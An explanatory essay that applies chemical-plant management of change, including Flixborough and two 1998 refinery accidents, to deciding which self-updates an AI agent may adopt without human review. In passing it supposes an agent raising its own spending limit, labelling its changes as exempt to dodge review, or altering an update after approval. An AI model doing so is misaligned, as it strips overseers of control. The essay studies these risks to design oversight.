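# Which Changes to Itself an Autonomous Agent May Apply Without Review: Criteria from Industrial Management of Change

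## What is a self-modification, and why might it need review?

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal by taking actions. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model picks a step, ordinary code carries it out (for example, by running a command or placing an order), and the model uses the result to pick the next step. Self-modification is a step that changes the agent itself. Many agents can now write notes for their own later use, rewrite the instructions they follow and add scripts to their own set of tools. A *self-update* is a change that an agent proposes to its own instructions, memory, tools, code, settings or model, and that would persist beyond the current task.

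The most important condition is that the change persists. An agent that repairs a faulty program but keeps nothing from the job has changed only the program, and it will approach the next job as before. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 108 methods by which coding agents change themselves, and counts a change as the agent's own only if the agent keeps it and uses it in later work. The survey calls an agent self-evolving only if the change also helps. A change that makes the agent worse is still a self-update, and it is the kind that someone would have wanted to stop.

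Suppose an agent reorders stock for a warehouse. It checks what is running low, chooses a supplier and places an order of up to $5,000. It keeps notes on suppliers, such as which ones deliver late, and it can edit its own instructions and the scripts it runs. If the agent corrects a supplier's telephone number in its notes, there is little cause for concern. It seems riskier for the agent to rewrite the script that calculates how much to buy, or to edit the $5,000 limit because the limit slows it down. Someone has to decide how to tell such changes apart before they take effect.

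### The parts of an agent, and how a change to each one lasts

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The *harness* is everything around the model that shapes what the agent does: instructions, memory, tools, and the code that runs them. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, divides an agent into six parts, and the warehouse agent has all of them.

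| Part | In the warehouse agent | How a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads the stock counts and picks the next step | New weights shape every later output |
| Instructions | "Reorder any item with less than two weeks' stock" | The harness sends the edited text to the model in every later session |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers | The note reaches the model at the start of a session, or whenever a search retrieves it |
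| Tools | Scripts that calculate quantities and place orders | The edited script runs each time the agent calls it |
| Controlling code | The loop that calls the model, runs the step it picks and stops when the job is done | Every later task passes through the changed loop |
| Governance limits | The $5,000 ceiling on an order | The new ceiling applies to every later order |

A model's *weights* are the numbers that are set in training and determine its outputs. They stay fixed in ordinary use, so a model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless the harness supplies it again. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a harness with eight components, each a file. The model receives the files containing standing instructions, hard constraints, memory and tool guidance on every call. It receives a *skill*, a written procedure for one kind of job, only when the agent invokes it. Editing one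 of these text files can therefore change how the agent behaves in later sessions.

How far a change reaches depends on which part of the agent is changed. Zhou and colleagues observe that a misleading memory may affect only the tasks that retrieve it, whereas a changed rule about when to stop, or what to check first, may affect every task. Changes to the model's weights reach furthest. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change to weights cannot be precisely reversed the way an edit to text can. Restoring an older copy of the model also discards every other change made since. This may be part of why products avoid changing weights. Of the 14 self-changing coding products that Zhou and colleagues list as of September 2026, most keep memories and skills, three document lasting changes to the way the agent organises its work, and none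 documents changes to the weights learned from a user's own projects.

The strength of a governance limit depends on where it is implemented. The $5,000 ceiling could be a sentence in the agent's instructions or a check in the payment system that rejects larger orders. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that the model treats instruction files and memories as context, "not enforced configuration". For users who want to block an action whatever the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that the surrounding program runs at a set point. An agent that can edit its instructions can delete the sentence about $5,000, but it can change the check in the payment system only if someone has given it permission to write there.

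### Proposing a change and adopting it

A self-update has two moments, and they are easy to run together because in many agents they happen in the same second. Zhou and colleagues separate them in notation. Let $A_t$ be the agent's configuration at round $t$, $\tau_t$ the record of what it did, and $f_t$ the feedback it got. An update mechanism $U$ uses these to produce a candidate:

$$\widetilde{A}_{t+1} = U(A_t, \tau_t, f_t)$$

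The tilde marks the candidate as a proposal. What the agent will actually be in the next round depends on a further step:

$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \widetilde{A}_{t+1} & \text{if the candidate is accepted} \\ A_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a lorry from one supplier turns up two days early. The warehouse agent drafts a note saying that this supplier delivers in three days, and a change to its own script so that it holds less spare stock of the supplier's goods. The drafts don't affect the warehouse until they are in the live files, but every later order for those goods then depends on them. An owner can therefore let an agent propose any self-update, as long as a *gate*, a check outside the agent's control, determines whether it takes lasting effect.

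The early lorry also shows why the agent's own success is weak evidence for the change. The order went well, but the lesson the agent drew from it may still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about software. Passing tests shows that a repair works, but not that the rule the agent took from it will help with the next fault. Lonkar adds two worries. A run of small improvements, each measured against the version just before it, can hide a decline from where the agent started. A candidate change can also alter whatever will later produce the evidence about it, for instance by changing the format of the output that an evaluator scores.

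Accepting a proposed change involves several decisions, which Zhou and colleagues think products often conflate. One is whether the evidence extends beyond the case that produced the proposal. Another is who has the authority to change the agent, which matters once several people share it. A third is whether the change should apply to one user, one project, or everybody.

### Gemini CLI and Claude Code

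Two coding agents handle adoption in nearly opposite ways, for much the same kind of change.

Google's *Auto Memory* documents an experimental memory feature in Gemini CLI, the company's coding agent for the command line. The feature is off by default. Once the user turns it on, it looks through past sessions in the background and drafts memory updates and skills. It skips sessions with fewer than 10 user messages or less than three hours of idle time. The drafts go to an inbox, and none reaches a later session until the user approves it. The background process cannot edit active memory files, settings or credentials. However, when a user explicitly tells the agent to keep an instruction, the agent can bypass the inbox and write it directly to a memory file.

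Gemini CLI stopped serving individual, AI Pro and AI Ultra accounts on 18 June 2026, while Standard and Enterprise subscriptions are unchanged, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that access through paid API keys would also continue.

Claude Code's equivalent is on by default in local sessions. The model writes notes about the user's preferences and corrections, decisions behind the project and places to look things up. When it saves notes, the user sees a message such as "Saved 2 memories". All the notes for one code repository go into one folder, and the first 200 lines of the index file (or the first 25 kilobytes, if that is less) load at the start of every conversation. The user can read, edit or delete the notes, or turn the feature off. Anthropic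 describes no step at which the user approves a note before it takes effect.

With Gemini CLI, a person reads an extracted memory before it takes effect, whereas with Claude Code a person may read it afterwards. The risk of the looser arrangement is limited because the notes belong to one repository on one machine and anyone who looks can read them, but it relies on somebody looking. Two large developers have picked different defaults for a short text note, which is about the mildest kind of self-update, so an agreed convention for scripts and controlling code would be surprising.

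### Management of change and the three classes

Operators of chemical plants have faced a similar question since an explosion at Flixborough, England, in 1974. They use *management of change* (MOC), a procedure for assessing and authorising changes to a hazardous plant before making them. It exempts a *replacement in kind*, meaning one that satisfies the design specification. A fitter can therefore swap a worn valve for another that meets the same specification without review. If the new valve falls outside the specification, for example because it is made of a different alloy, someone must first work out how the alloy might behave in that pipe.

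An agent's instructions and notes have no design specification in this sense. The nearest counterpart would be an *envelope*, a set of written limits, fixed in advance, within which a component may vary without review. With envelopes, an owner could sort self-updates into three classes. An *automatic* change, perhaps the corrected telephone number, takes effect after machine checks alone. A *reviewed* change, perhaps the new formula for order quantities, takes effect only after an independent reviewer approves it. A *forbidden* change, perhaps a higher spending limit, is one that only the agent's owners may apply. These placements are guesses until there are criteria for sorting. The classes and criteria are a proposal, argued from industrial practice and from experiments on agents, not an established standard.

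### What review costs, and what its absence costs

Review takes people's time. If the warehouse agent proposed 40 changes a day and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, review would take six hours and forty minutes, most of a working day. Review also delays or discards changes that would have helped. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) reports that agents that learned from clean experience scored 2.6 to 6.5 percentage points above their starting versions, averaged over six benchmarks, with every combination of learning method and model. But under some kinds of noise, with no attacker involved, the agents kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that improvement.

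When an agent modifies itself without review, its errors persist. Lin and colleagues explain that resetting an agent after each session clears a successful attack, but if the agent writes to its own memory and tools, the attack can survive into later sessions. They write about attackers, but an honest mistake persists in the same way.

Errors can also build on one another. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, thirty times in a row, without showing the models any task or result. They then ran agents on the rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. On a set of medical calculations, agents with the thirtieth version did worse (78.7%) than agents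 with no skill at all (81.1%). This seems to happen because each rewrite makes the text more like what the model would have written anyway. After thirty rounds, the skills kept only 23.1% of the items that the model never produced by itself, compared with 84.2% of the items it always produced. In the warehouse, the entries most at risk would be unusual local facts, such as a supplier closing for the whole of August. The lack of any feedback makes this a harsh test, and about half the damage came with the first rewrite, so later rewrites each did less.

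In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that wrote down new skills after each of five rounds of computer tasks. When it kept every skill, its performance rose until the third round and then fell, ending 2 points above its level after the first round. Deleting the faulty skills recovered only 17% of the loss, because the agent had them in view when it wrote later ones. Another version had a gate that checked skills before they entered its library. It scored slightly lower at first because the gate also rejected some harmless skills, but it finished 10 points above the ungated agent's best round. The agent learned from only 50 tasks and the final test had 25, so a difference of 2 points is one task or less. The result favours checking skills before adoption over deleting faulty ones afterwards, but because the gate used automated checks with no human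 reviewer, it leaves open how much of the checking needs a person.

The usual remedy for a bad software change is *rollback*, which means restoring an earlier configuration. Lonkar notes that rollback cannot reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world. If the warehouse agent spends a month placing orders based on a wrong note, its owner can restore last month's file in a few seconds, but that won't remove the pallets already delivered to the loading dock.

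## How do chemical plants decide which changes need review?

In the United States, a plant that holds large amounts of dangerous chemicals must follow *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that took effect in 1992. Paragraph (l) of the standard, which engineers usually cite as 29 CFR 1910.119(l), covers management of change. In the notice that introduced the standard, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA explained that it included this paragraph because many of the accidents it had reviewed, including Flixborough, resulted from a change to the process.

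OSHA does not seem close to revising the standard. J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reported that the agency had moved the revision to a list of long-term actions. The law firm Orr & Reno also places it on that list, which covers items on which OSHA expects to take no new step within 12 months.

### What counts as a change

Under the standard, an employer needs a written system for managing any change to the chemicals, equipment, technology or procedures of a hazardous process, as well as any change to the site's facilities that has an effect on such a process. OSHA added "procedures" to its first draft of this list after Air Products and Chemicals, a gas company, objected that a new way of operating the plant should get the same scrutiny as new piping. In its guidance, OSHA also counts revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms and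 interlocks (devices that automatically block a dangerous operation).

OSHA's enforcement manual of January 2024, which Keith (2024) adopted for Alaska in *Program Directive No. 24-04*, applies management of change to the frequency of inspections and tests. A plant that starts testing a relief valve every two years instead of every year needs a review, even though it has altered no hardware. Most self-updates also change words or code rather than hardware, so the plant rule is closer to them than it might seem. The warehouse agent would be making much the same kind of change if it edited its script to count stock weekly instead of daily.

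A change falls outside the procedure if it does not affect a hazardous process or if it is a replacement in kind, which OSHA defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The American Iron and Steel Institute pointed out that steelworks buildings are very large and that an owner could alter much of the structure without affecting the process inside, so OSHA limited the rule to facility changes that affect the process.

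That wording came from Exxon, which noted that the term does not mean a part of the same brand and model number. A plant therefore compares the new part with the written specification, not with the old part. If each valve only had to resemble the one before it, small differences could add up over ten replacements to a valve that nobody would have approved. Lonkar has the same worry about long runs of small improvements to an agent.

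### Two replacement valves

Suppose a valve wears out in a pipe that carries ammonia. The valve's specification calls for a steel body and a particular size, pressure rating and type of seal.

If the storeroom has a valve from another manufacturer that meets every item in the specification, fitting it is a replacement in kind and needs no management-of-change review. In effect, engineers did the review years earlier, when they worked out which properties of a valve matter in this pipe. The plant must still make sure that its spare parts suit the process, that fitters install them correctly, and that its equipment records are up to date. Under the manual that Keith adopted, it need not file a management-of-change form to prove that the swap was in kind. An agent that updates itself automatically would likewise have to leave a record.

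Now suppose the storeroom has only a brass valve, which has the right size and pressure rating and would bolt straight into place. OSHA gives a switch from steel to brass as an example of a subtle change that someone needs to evaluate. It matters here because the pipe carries ammonia, which can crack brass. The brass valve fails the specification, so the plant's written procedure has to address five matters before anyone installs it. The table shows them alongside a self-update that would also need review, a new formula for how much spare stock the warehouse agent holds.

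| To settle before the change | Brass valve | New stock formula |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | Steel valves are out of stock for six weeks | Three deliveries arrived early, so the agent wants to hold less |
| Effect on safety and health (for the agent, any harm) | The brass may crack and release ammonia | One late delivery could leave customers without goods |
| Changes to operating procedures | Operators might have to check the valve for leaks every shift | The instruction to reorder at two weeks' stock may no longer fit |
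| Time period | Until a steel valve arrives | The quiet season only, or for good |
| Authorisation | An engineer who understands corrosion, and a manager | Whoever answers for the stock budget |

The second row probably decides the valve case, so the plant borrows a steel valve or shuts the line. If the pipe carried dry nitrogen, the same questions might take a few minutes to answer, and the change might be approved. The rule doesn't presume that a change is bad, and it lets the employer decide who may authorise one. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, an article in the trade magazine *The Chemical Engineer*, recommends that the seniority of the person approving a change match the risk that remains after precautions.

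After a change is approved, the employer must inform and train the people whose work it affects before that part of the plant starts up again. Several companies wanted to limit this duty to operators. OSHA refused, because a maintenance or contract worker who hadn't heard about a change might cause an accident by doing the job the usual way. An agent's changes can cause a similar problem. If the warehouse agent reorganises the file that lists its orders, the accounts department's software may read the wrong column, even though the agent still works correctly.

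The employer must also update any of the plant's technical information and operating procedures that the change has made out of date. If engineers approve a new seal material but nobody amends the specification, the next fitter will judge whether a replacement is "in kind" using a document that no longer describes the pipe. According to the manual, employers should keep records of changes to equipment and chemicals for the life of the process, since anyone planning a later change needs to know about the earlier ones.

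The exemption is reliable only if the specification is complete. If the document gave the valve's size and pressure rating but not its material, the brass valve would pass. The exemption also relies on an honest and competent comparison, which the plant's own staff usually make. OSHA requires employers to audit their compliance at least every three years, and its inspectors can issue citations, but neither happens when a fitter selects the valve. An agent that could label its own changes "in kind" could easily avoid review, so the gate should make the comparison.

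### Why a small change still needs review

Even a small change must go through management of change unless it is a replacement in kind. In a letter to Chevron, OSHA (1996) distinguishes this requirement from a second procedure, the *pre-startup safety review*. In that review, the employer confirms, before any hazardous chemical enters the process, that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place and that the workers have been trained. A modified plant needs the review only if the modification is significant enough to change its *process safety information*, the file of limits, materials and diagrams that describes the process. Smaller modifications can skip the pre-startup review.

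| What the plant does | Management of change | Pre-startup safety review | Full hazard analysis before start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a part in kind | No | No | No |
| Makes a slight modification that leaves the process safety information as it was | Yes | No | No |
| Adds a spare pump beside an existing one | Yes | Yes, because the piping diagram changes | No, but it must assess the effect on safety and health |
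| Builds a separate new facility | No, because it affects no existing process | Yes | Yes |

So every change that isn't in kind must be reviewed, though the amount of review varies with the change. The letter doesn't explain why OSHA drew the line there, but a good reason is that somebody has to look at a modification, at least briefly, to find out that it is slight. Checking whether a part meets its specification doesn't require judging the consequences, because whoever wrote the specification already judged them.

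The size of a self-update is an equally poor guide to whether it needs review. If an owner exempted only edits below a certain length, the warehouse agent could raise its $5,000 order limit to $50,000 without review, because that edit adds a single zero. Refreshing the stock counts of 4,000 items would need review because it changes thousands of numbers, even though it may be entirely routine.

Giving every small change a long review would be a heavy burden. OSHA suggests that when a change's effect is minor and well understood, a checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough, as long as the people affected hear about the change. For a complex design change, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Mundy warns that a slow process can delay safety improvements or tempt people to bypass it. Review of an agent's changes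 could likewise range from one person's thirty-second approval using a short list of questions to an afternoon's work by a team.

### Temporary, emergency and organisational changes

Temporary changes are easy to overlook because people don't think of them as changes to the plant, but OSHA notes that they have caused a number of catastrophes. The pipe that failed at Flixborough, for example, was a temporary bypass. Temporary changes go through the same procedure as permanent ones, but OSHA also advises employers to set and monitor a time limit, since a temporary change may otherwise become permanent, and to use the procedure to make sure that equipment and operating procedures return to their original condition afterwards.

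The expiry date matters because the reviewers assessed the change only for a limited period. A hose that is safe for two weeks may not be safe for two years. Mundy recommends that managers track how many temporary changes are in place and how many are past their due date. He also recommends counting the permanent changes that still have unfinished tasks, such as updating diagrams, six months after they took effect.

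Agents frequently make temporary changes, often without marking them as temporary. While one supplier's drivers are on strike, the warehouse agent might note "order cardboard from the second supplier". If the strike ends after nine days but the note stays, the warehouse keeps paying the second supplier's higher prices until somebody notices. Temporary changes are easier to remove in software than in a plant, because a program can delete a note automatically on its expiry date, while a fitter has to remove a hose by hand.

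The US rule makes no exception for emergencies, and requires its five matters to be addressed "prior to any change". But plants run through the night and at weekends, when most of the engineers are at home, and operators sometimes can't follow a procedure as written. According to Mundy, some companies allow a streamlined emergency review that keeps the core parts of the normal process, then carry out a fuller assessment at the first opportunity. He argues that this is safe only if someone competent to decide whether the change is permissible is available whenever the plant is running.

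Many owners of agents would not meet that condition. If a supplier redesigns its website on a Saturday night and the ordering script stops working, the agent can probably repair the script within minutes. Under an emergency procedure like Mundy's, a person on call would have to approve the repair temporarily, until someone could examine it properly on Monday. If nobody is on call, the agent would stop ordering from that supplier for the weekend, as a plant would shut the line.

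Organisational changes are the hardest to recognise because nobody touches the equipment. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum to OSHA's regional administrators, explains when they require review. Cutting the number of operators may leave the rest unable to carry out the existing procedures, and cutting the maintenance budget may mean fewer inspections. Both decisions require a management-of-change review because they affect how the plant runs. Replacing an office worker whose duties don't involve operations or maintenance does not. Fairfax also lists mergers, contracting out and loss of experience among the possible triggers.

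Under guidance from Contra Costa Health, the health department of a Californian county with several oil refineries, plants must review changes to permanent staffing in operations, maintenance, health and safety or emergency response before making them, and consult employees during the review. A staffing change that lasts more than 90 days counts as permanent, so a plant can't avoid review by continuing to call it temporary. Mundy finds that the industry still doesn't manage organisational change consistently. People can leave at any time, some of what they know is difficult to measure, and the risk of losing them is hard to compare with the risk of an equipment change such as a new pipe.

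The people around an agent can change as well. Suppose a purchasing manager reads the warehouse agent's proposed updates every morning, then leaves, and her replacement approves everything unread. The change of manager isn't a self-update, because the agent didn't propose it and none of the agent's files changed, but updates that require review no longer get it. An owner who copied only the engineering half of management of change would miss this problem.

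### What would an agent's design specification be?

The exemption for replacements in kind depends on a specification, and nobody has fully specified how an agent built on a language model will behave. Engineers can list a few properties of the valve and know how each affects the pipe. The owner of the warehouse agent can write down its purpose, perhaps "keep the shelves stocked at reasonable cost", but no machine can check a new supplier note against that purpose. The measurable properties of a note, such as its length, also don't determine what the model will do after reading it.

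One could therefore object that the idea doesn't carry over to self-updates. A change is in kind only if it satisfies a specification, so without one, no self-update qualifies. Either a person reviews every self-update, or "in kind" comes to mean "looks harmless at a glance". The second outcome is a real danger. Someone skimming the skills that models rewrote for Guo and colleagues might well have taken them for tidier copies, yet agents did worse with them.

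The objection is right about an agent as a whole, but plants apply the term "replacement in kind" to parts, not to a whole plant. The exemption works because someone can list the requirements for a gasket, even though no engineer can list everything a refinery might do. In the manual that Keith adopted, a gasket that meets the original design specification is a replacement in kind, while one of a different material, composition, shape, size or design needs management of change.

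Plants also have controls that more closely resemble an agent's adjustable settings. The standard requires written upper and lower safe limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, and an evaluation of what happens if the process goes outside them. OSHA explains that operators need the flexibility to run the process within these limits, so they can make adjustments there without review, but running it outside them requires review and approval. If a plant has lost its original technical information, OSHA allows the employer to develop it again alongside the hazard analysis, in enough detail to support that analysis.

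For an agent, the equivalent would be an envelope for each component simple enough to have one. The warehouse agent might have these three envelopes.

| Component | Envelope | A change inside it | A change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's telephone number | 8 to 15 digits, in an existing record | Correcting one digit | Typing a sentence of advice into the field |
| The tool for tracking deliveries | Any of four named scripts that can only read data | Switching from one script to another | Using a script that the agent has just written |
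| Days of spare stock | A whole number from 5 to 20 | Going from 12 to 9 | Going to 0 |

Write $E_c$ for the set of values that the envelope of component $c$ allows. A self-update that changes the component from $v_c$ to $v'_c$ is then in kind if

$$v'_c \in E_c \quad \text{and} \quad v'_k = v_k \ \text{ for every other component } k.$$

The first condition does not depend on the old value $v_c$, just as the assessment of a new valve does not depend on the old one. The second condition stops an agent from combining an unrelated edit with a permitted one. A program can check both conditions without any information about the change's purpose.

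Settings that each stay within their own envelope can still cause problems in combination. Suppose a second setting determines how many days of demand each order covers, with an envelope of 7 to 28. If an order arrives just as stock falls to the spare level, the warehouse holds the spare stock plus the whole order. At the top of both ranges that is 20 + 28 = 48 days' worth of goods, which won't fit if the warehouse only has room for 40. The agent could reach this point through two updates, each of them in kind. The owner therefore also needs to limit the sum of the two settings to 40. OSHA similarly treats a group of interconnected vessels as a single process.

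A correctly formatted value can also be wrong, as when a telephone number has the right number of digits but belongs to a stranger. That mistake wastes a minute if staff call only to ask where a lorry is, but it could lead the company to send a large payment to a thief if the finance team calls to confirm a supplier's new bank details. An envelope that checks only the format could be reasonable for the first use, but not for the second. Whoever writes an envelope has to work out what the worst permitted value would do, as plants do when they evaluate deviations from their limits.

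Much of what agents write about themselves has no useful envelope. For example, a program could check the length of an ordinary note such as "The second supplier is unreliable, so use the third where possible", but not its accuracy or its effect on the next hundred orders. Notes like this would have to go to a reviewer. Most products keep memories and skills largely as free text, so envelopes might at first exempt only a small share of self-updates from review.

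An owner could enlarge that share by redesigning what the agent records. For example, the agent could enter an average delay of 2.3 days in a numeric field instead of writing that a supplier is unreliable. The harness would calculate the figure from delivery records, and the field would have its own range. The owner would have to approve the new field and its limits first. Similarly, a plant operator may freely adjust a setting within its operating limits, but changing a limit needs review because the limits are part of the written procedures.

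## What happened when changes were made without proper review?

In 1974 chemical companies generally had no procedure for managing change. Nypro, which ran the works at Flixborough, had none either, according to *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body. Nypro made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. One stage of its process used six reactors in a row. They held cyclohexane, a liquid that burns much like petrol, at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is roughly atmospheric pressure). Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the liquid flowed downhill between them through short pipes 28 inches wide.

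After the explosion, a public Court of Inquiry heard 173 witnesses over 70 days. Its report, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), concluded that a modification had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant.

### From a water spray to a bypass pipe

The trouble began when staff sprayed cooling water onto the outside of reactor 5 to dilute small leaks of cyclohexane. An additive had made the water rich in nitrates, which can crack steel that is under stress, and the reactor's outer shell was mild steel. Mundy gives the spray as an example of a change that nobody recognised as one. He is also not sure that a review would have caught the problem, because the reviewers would have needed both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew how it might corrode the shell.

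On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from reactor 5 and shut the plant down. By the next morning they had traced the leak to a vertical crack about six feet long. The managers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect reactor 4 directly to reactor 6 with a bypass pipe, and restart with the remaining five. At the meeting, only an engineer named Blackman was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew why the reactor had cracked or whether the other five were cracking too. The rest treated the bypass as routine plumbing, and nobody there noticed that the two openings it had to join were at different heights.

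The openings were 28 inches wide, and the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Staff calculated that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could withstand the working pressure. But the pipe the workshop built had two bends, because the openings were at different heights. Each end connected to a bellows, a corrugated steel sleeve that lets pipework expand as it heats up.

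The bends matter because of a force that a straight pipe doesn't produce. If the pressure is $P$ and the bellows has a cross-section of area $A$, the contents push on each end of the pipe with a force $PA$, which was about 38 tonnes at Flixborough. Suppose the two pushes are out of line by a distance $2e$, and the centres of the bellows are $2L$ apart. The pushes then tend to turn the pipe, and each bellows has to resist with a sideways force

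$$F = \frac{PAe}{L}.$$

In a straight pipe $e = 0$, so $F = 0$, and a calculation for a straight pipe could not have revealed the problem. In the bypass, $F$ was about 2.8 tonnes, while a bellows in normal service should bear no sideways force. The manufacturer's guide explained clearly, with diagrams, that two bellows out of line in one pipe need proper support, but nobody at Nypro consulted it.

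The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. Blackman sketched a support that would have fixed the pipe to the base of the reactors, but nobody built it and he did not insist on it. Instead, the pipe rested on four scaffold poles, which the fitters had put there to carry its weight during assembly. Nothing held it down or stopped it from moving sideways.

### What Nypro tested

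Accounts differ on whether anyone tested the finished pipe. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that nobody pressure-tested the installed pipework. According to the Court, nobody tested the pipe before fitting it, but once it was in place, staff filled the plant with nitrogen to about 4 kg/cm² and found a leak. They removed the pipe, rewelded it and put it back. They then repeated the test at 4 kg/cm², raised the pressure to 9 kg/cm² and found no leaks.

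These tests could find a hole, but they did little to show how strong the pipe was, because the test pressure of 9 kg/cm² was barely above the normal working pressure of 8.8 kg/cm². The safety valves would not open until the pressure reached 11 kg/cm². The British Standard required a test at 1.3 times the design pressure or more, which is at least about 11.4 kg/cm² if the design pressure is taken to be the working pressure. The Court concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the pipe and averted the disaster.

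The warehouse agent could pass a similarly weak test. If it tested its new stock formula on last month's orders, and last month was ordinary, the test would show that the formula runs without errors and works in an ordinary month, but not how it performs when a supplier closes or demand doubles.

### Two quiet months and an afternoon

The reactors were running again by 4 am on 1 April, less than five days after the leak. For two months the bypass caused no trouble. People often glanced at it, and one witness noticed that it lifted slightly off its poles under pressure, but nobody inspected it closely.

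On 29 May staff shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere, and in the early hours of 1 June they began restarting it. Pressure tends to overshoot during a start-up, and at least one technician used to let it climb to about 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before releasing gas. This was harmless in the original plant, because the equipment could withstand far more and the safety valves would open at 11 kg/cm², but it was no longer harmless with the bypass in place. An engineering professor, D. E. Newland, estimated for the inquiry that at 150 to 160°C the pipe had a low probability of rupturing at 9.1 to 9.3 kg/cm² and an even chance at 9.7 to 9.9.

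So the modification had made an existing habit dangerous without changing it. Agents have habits like this too. Suppose the warehouse agent resends an order if the supplier doesn't reply within an hour. That does no harm while the ordering tool discards duplicates. If the agent then switches to a faster tool that doesn't discard them, the same habit will sometimes make it buy the same goods twice. A reviewer who looked only at the new tool might find nothing wrong with it.

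Nobody knows exactly what happened in the last shift, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed its instruments. Nitrogen was running short that day, which gave the operators a reason to release as little gas as possible. Shortly before 4.53 pm the bypass tore away, leaving a 28-inch hole in each of the two reactors, and a cloud of cyclohexane vapour escaped and exploded. Twenty-eight people died, 18 of them in the control room. It was a Saturday, and many more people would have died on a working day.

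Everyone at the inquiry agreed that the bypass released the cloud, but they disagreed about why the bypass failed. Investigators had found a 50-inch split in a nearby 8-inch pipe. Dr J. I. Cox, a consultant advising Nypro, argued that this smaller pipe failed first and that a minor explosion then brought down the bypass. The Court rejected his theory because it required a long series of unlikely events. It found that the bypass had failed under internal pressure alone, which was a single event of low probability.

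People continued to dispute the cause after the inquiry. HSE still accepts that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture. Process Engineering's *Flixborough 25 years on* puts forward a "water theory", that the cause was water suddenly boiling inside the plant, and reports that HSE was running experiments on it. HSE was also looking again at why reactor 5 had failed. If Cox was right, reviewing the bypass would not have prevented the first explosion, though a properly supported pipe would probably have had a better chance of surviving it. On every theory, nobody at Nypro knew that the bypass was much weaker than the plant around it.

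### Two improvised procedures in 1998

Changes made without proper review still led to accidents after Flixborough, even under regulation. The American rule on management of change had been in force for six years when two such accidents happened about six weeks apart. *Management of Change* (2001), a bulletin from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes both. In each, the fatal or nearly fatal step was a procedure that staff had improvised, with no new equipment involved.

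The more serious case was at an oil refinery in Anacortes, Washington. One unit there turned tar-like oil into coke, a solid resembling coal, inside drums several storeys high. On 24 November 1998 a storm cut off the refinery's power while one drum was about 7% full. Workers normally cooled a drum with steam and then water before opening it, but this time hardened oil had blocked the inlet pipe.

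A similar thing had happened in 1996. That time, staff put water into the partly filled drum, and when they opened it, water, heavy oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended a written procedure for such drums, but nobody completed one, so in 1998 the supervisor and operators had to decide for themselves what to do. No engineer attended their meeting. They decided against adding much water because of the 1996 spill. The bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on the outside read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (430°C) for a typical full drum. They concluded that the contents had cooled enough for them to open the drum, as long as they injected some steam first.

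Only the material next to the wall had cooled. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool, but it had been standing for only about a day and a half. When the workers opened it, hot vapour escaped and caught fire, and six people died. The workers had taken care to keep the number of people nearby to a minimum, and those who unbolted the drum wore breathing apparatus. But these precautions were mostly meant for toxic fumes and a flow of tar, because nobody had realised that the middle of the drum was still hot.

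At CONDEA Vista, a detergent chemicals plant in Baltimore, experts did examine a blocked reactor. About three months earlier, the plant had started feeding the reactor with powdered aluminium instead of aluminium chloride. The aluminium was denser, so it sank and helped form a sludge that blocked the bottom outlet. A chemist tested a sample in the laboratory and found that it gave off heat and gas when mixed with water. He and an engineer calculated that a large amount of water, added quickly, would absorb the heat. Staff added the water on 13 October 1998, the temperature seemed to settle, and the two men went home.

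That evening, the shift supervisor suggested to the process supervisor by telephone that a short burst of steam might clear the blockage. He then left a one-line instruction for the night shift to use steam. The night supervisor didn't know the steam was meant to be brief, so he had an operator inject it continuously, and within minutes the reactor exploded. Four people were injured, and the damage came to about $13 million.

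The water plan was also flawed. The thermometer that reassured the chemist and the engineer was in a stagnant pipe and didn't show the reactor's temperature. But the steam was a second change, and the only analysis it got was a telephone call. An owner who approves an agent's self-update could have the same problem if the agent adjusts the update between approval and adoption, because the approval covers only the version the reviewer read.

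The CSB notes that neither case was an emergency requiring a quick decision. It recommends that plants apply management of change to unusual situations and departures from normal procedure, as well as to physical alterations. A rule for self-updates would cover less. If the warehouse agent finds a risky way around a blocked order but doesn't save it for next time, it has made no self-update. Reviewing only self-updates would therefore miss an incident like Anacortes the first time it happened, and the owner would need other controls on what the agent may do during a task.

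### How many accidents involve a badly managed change?

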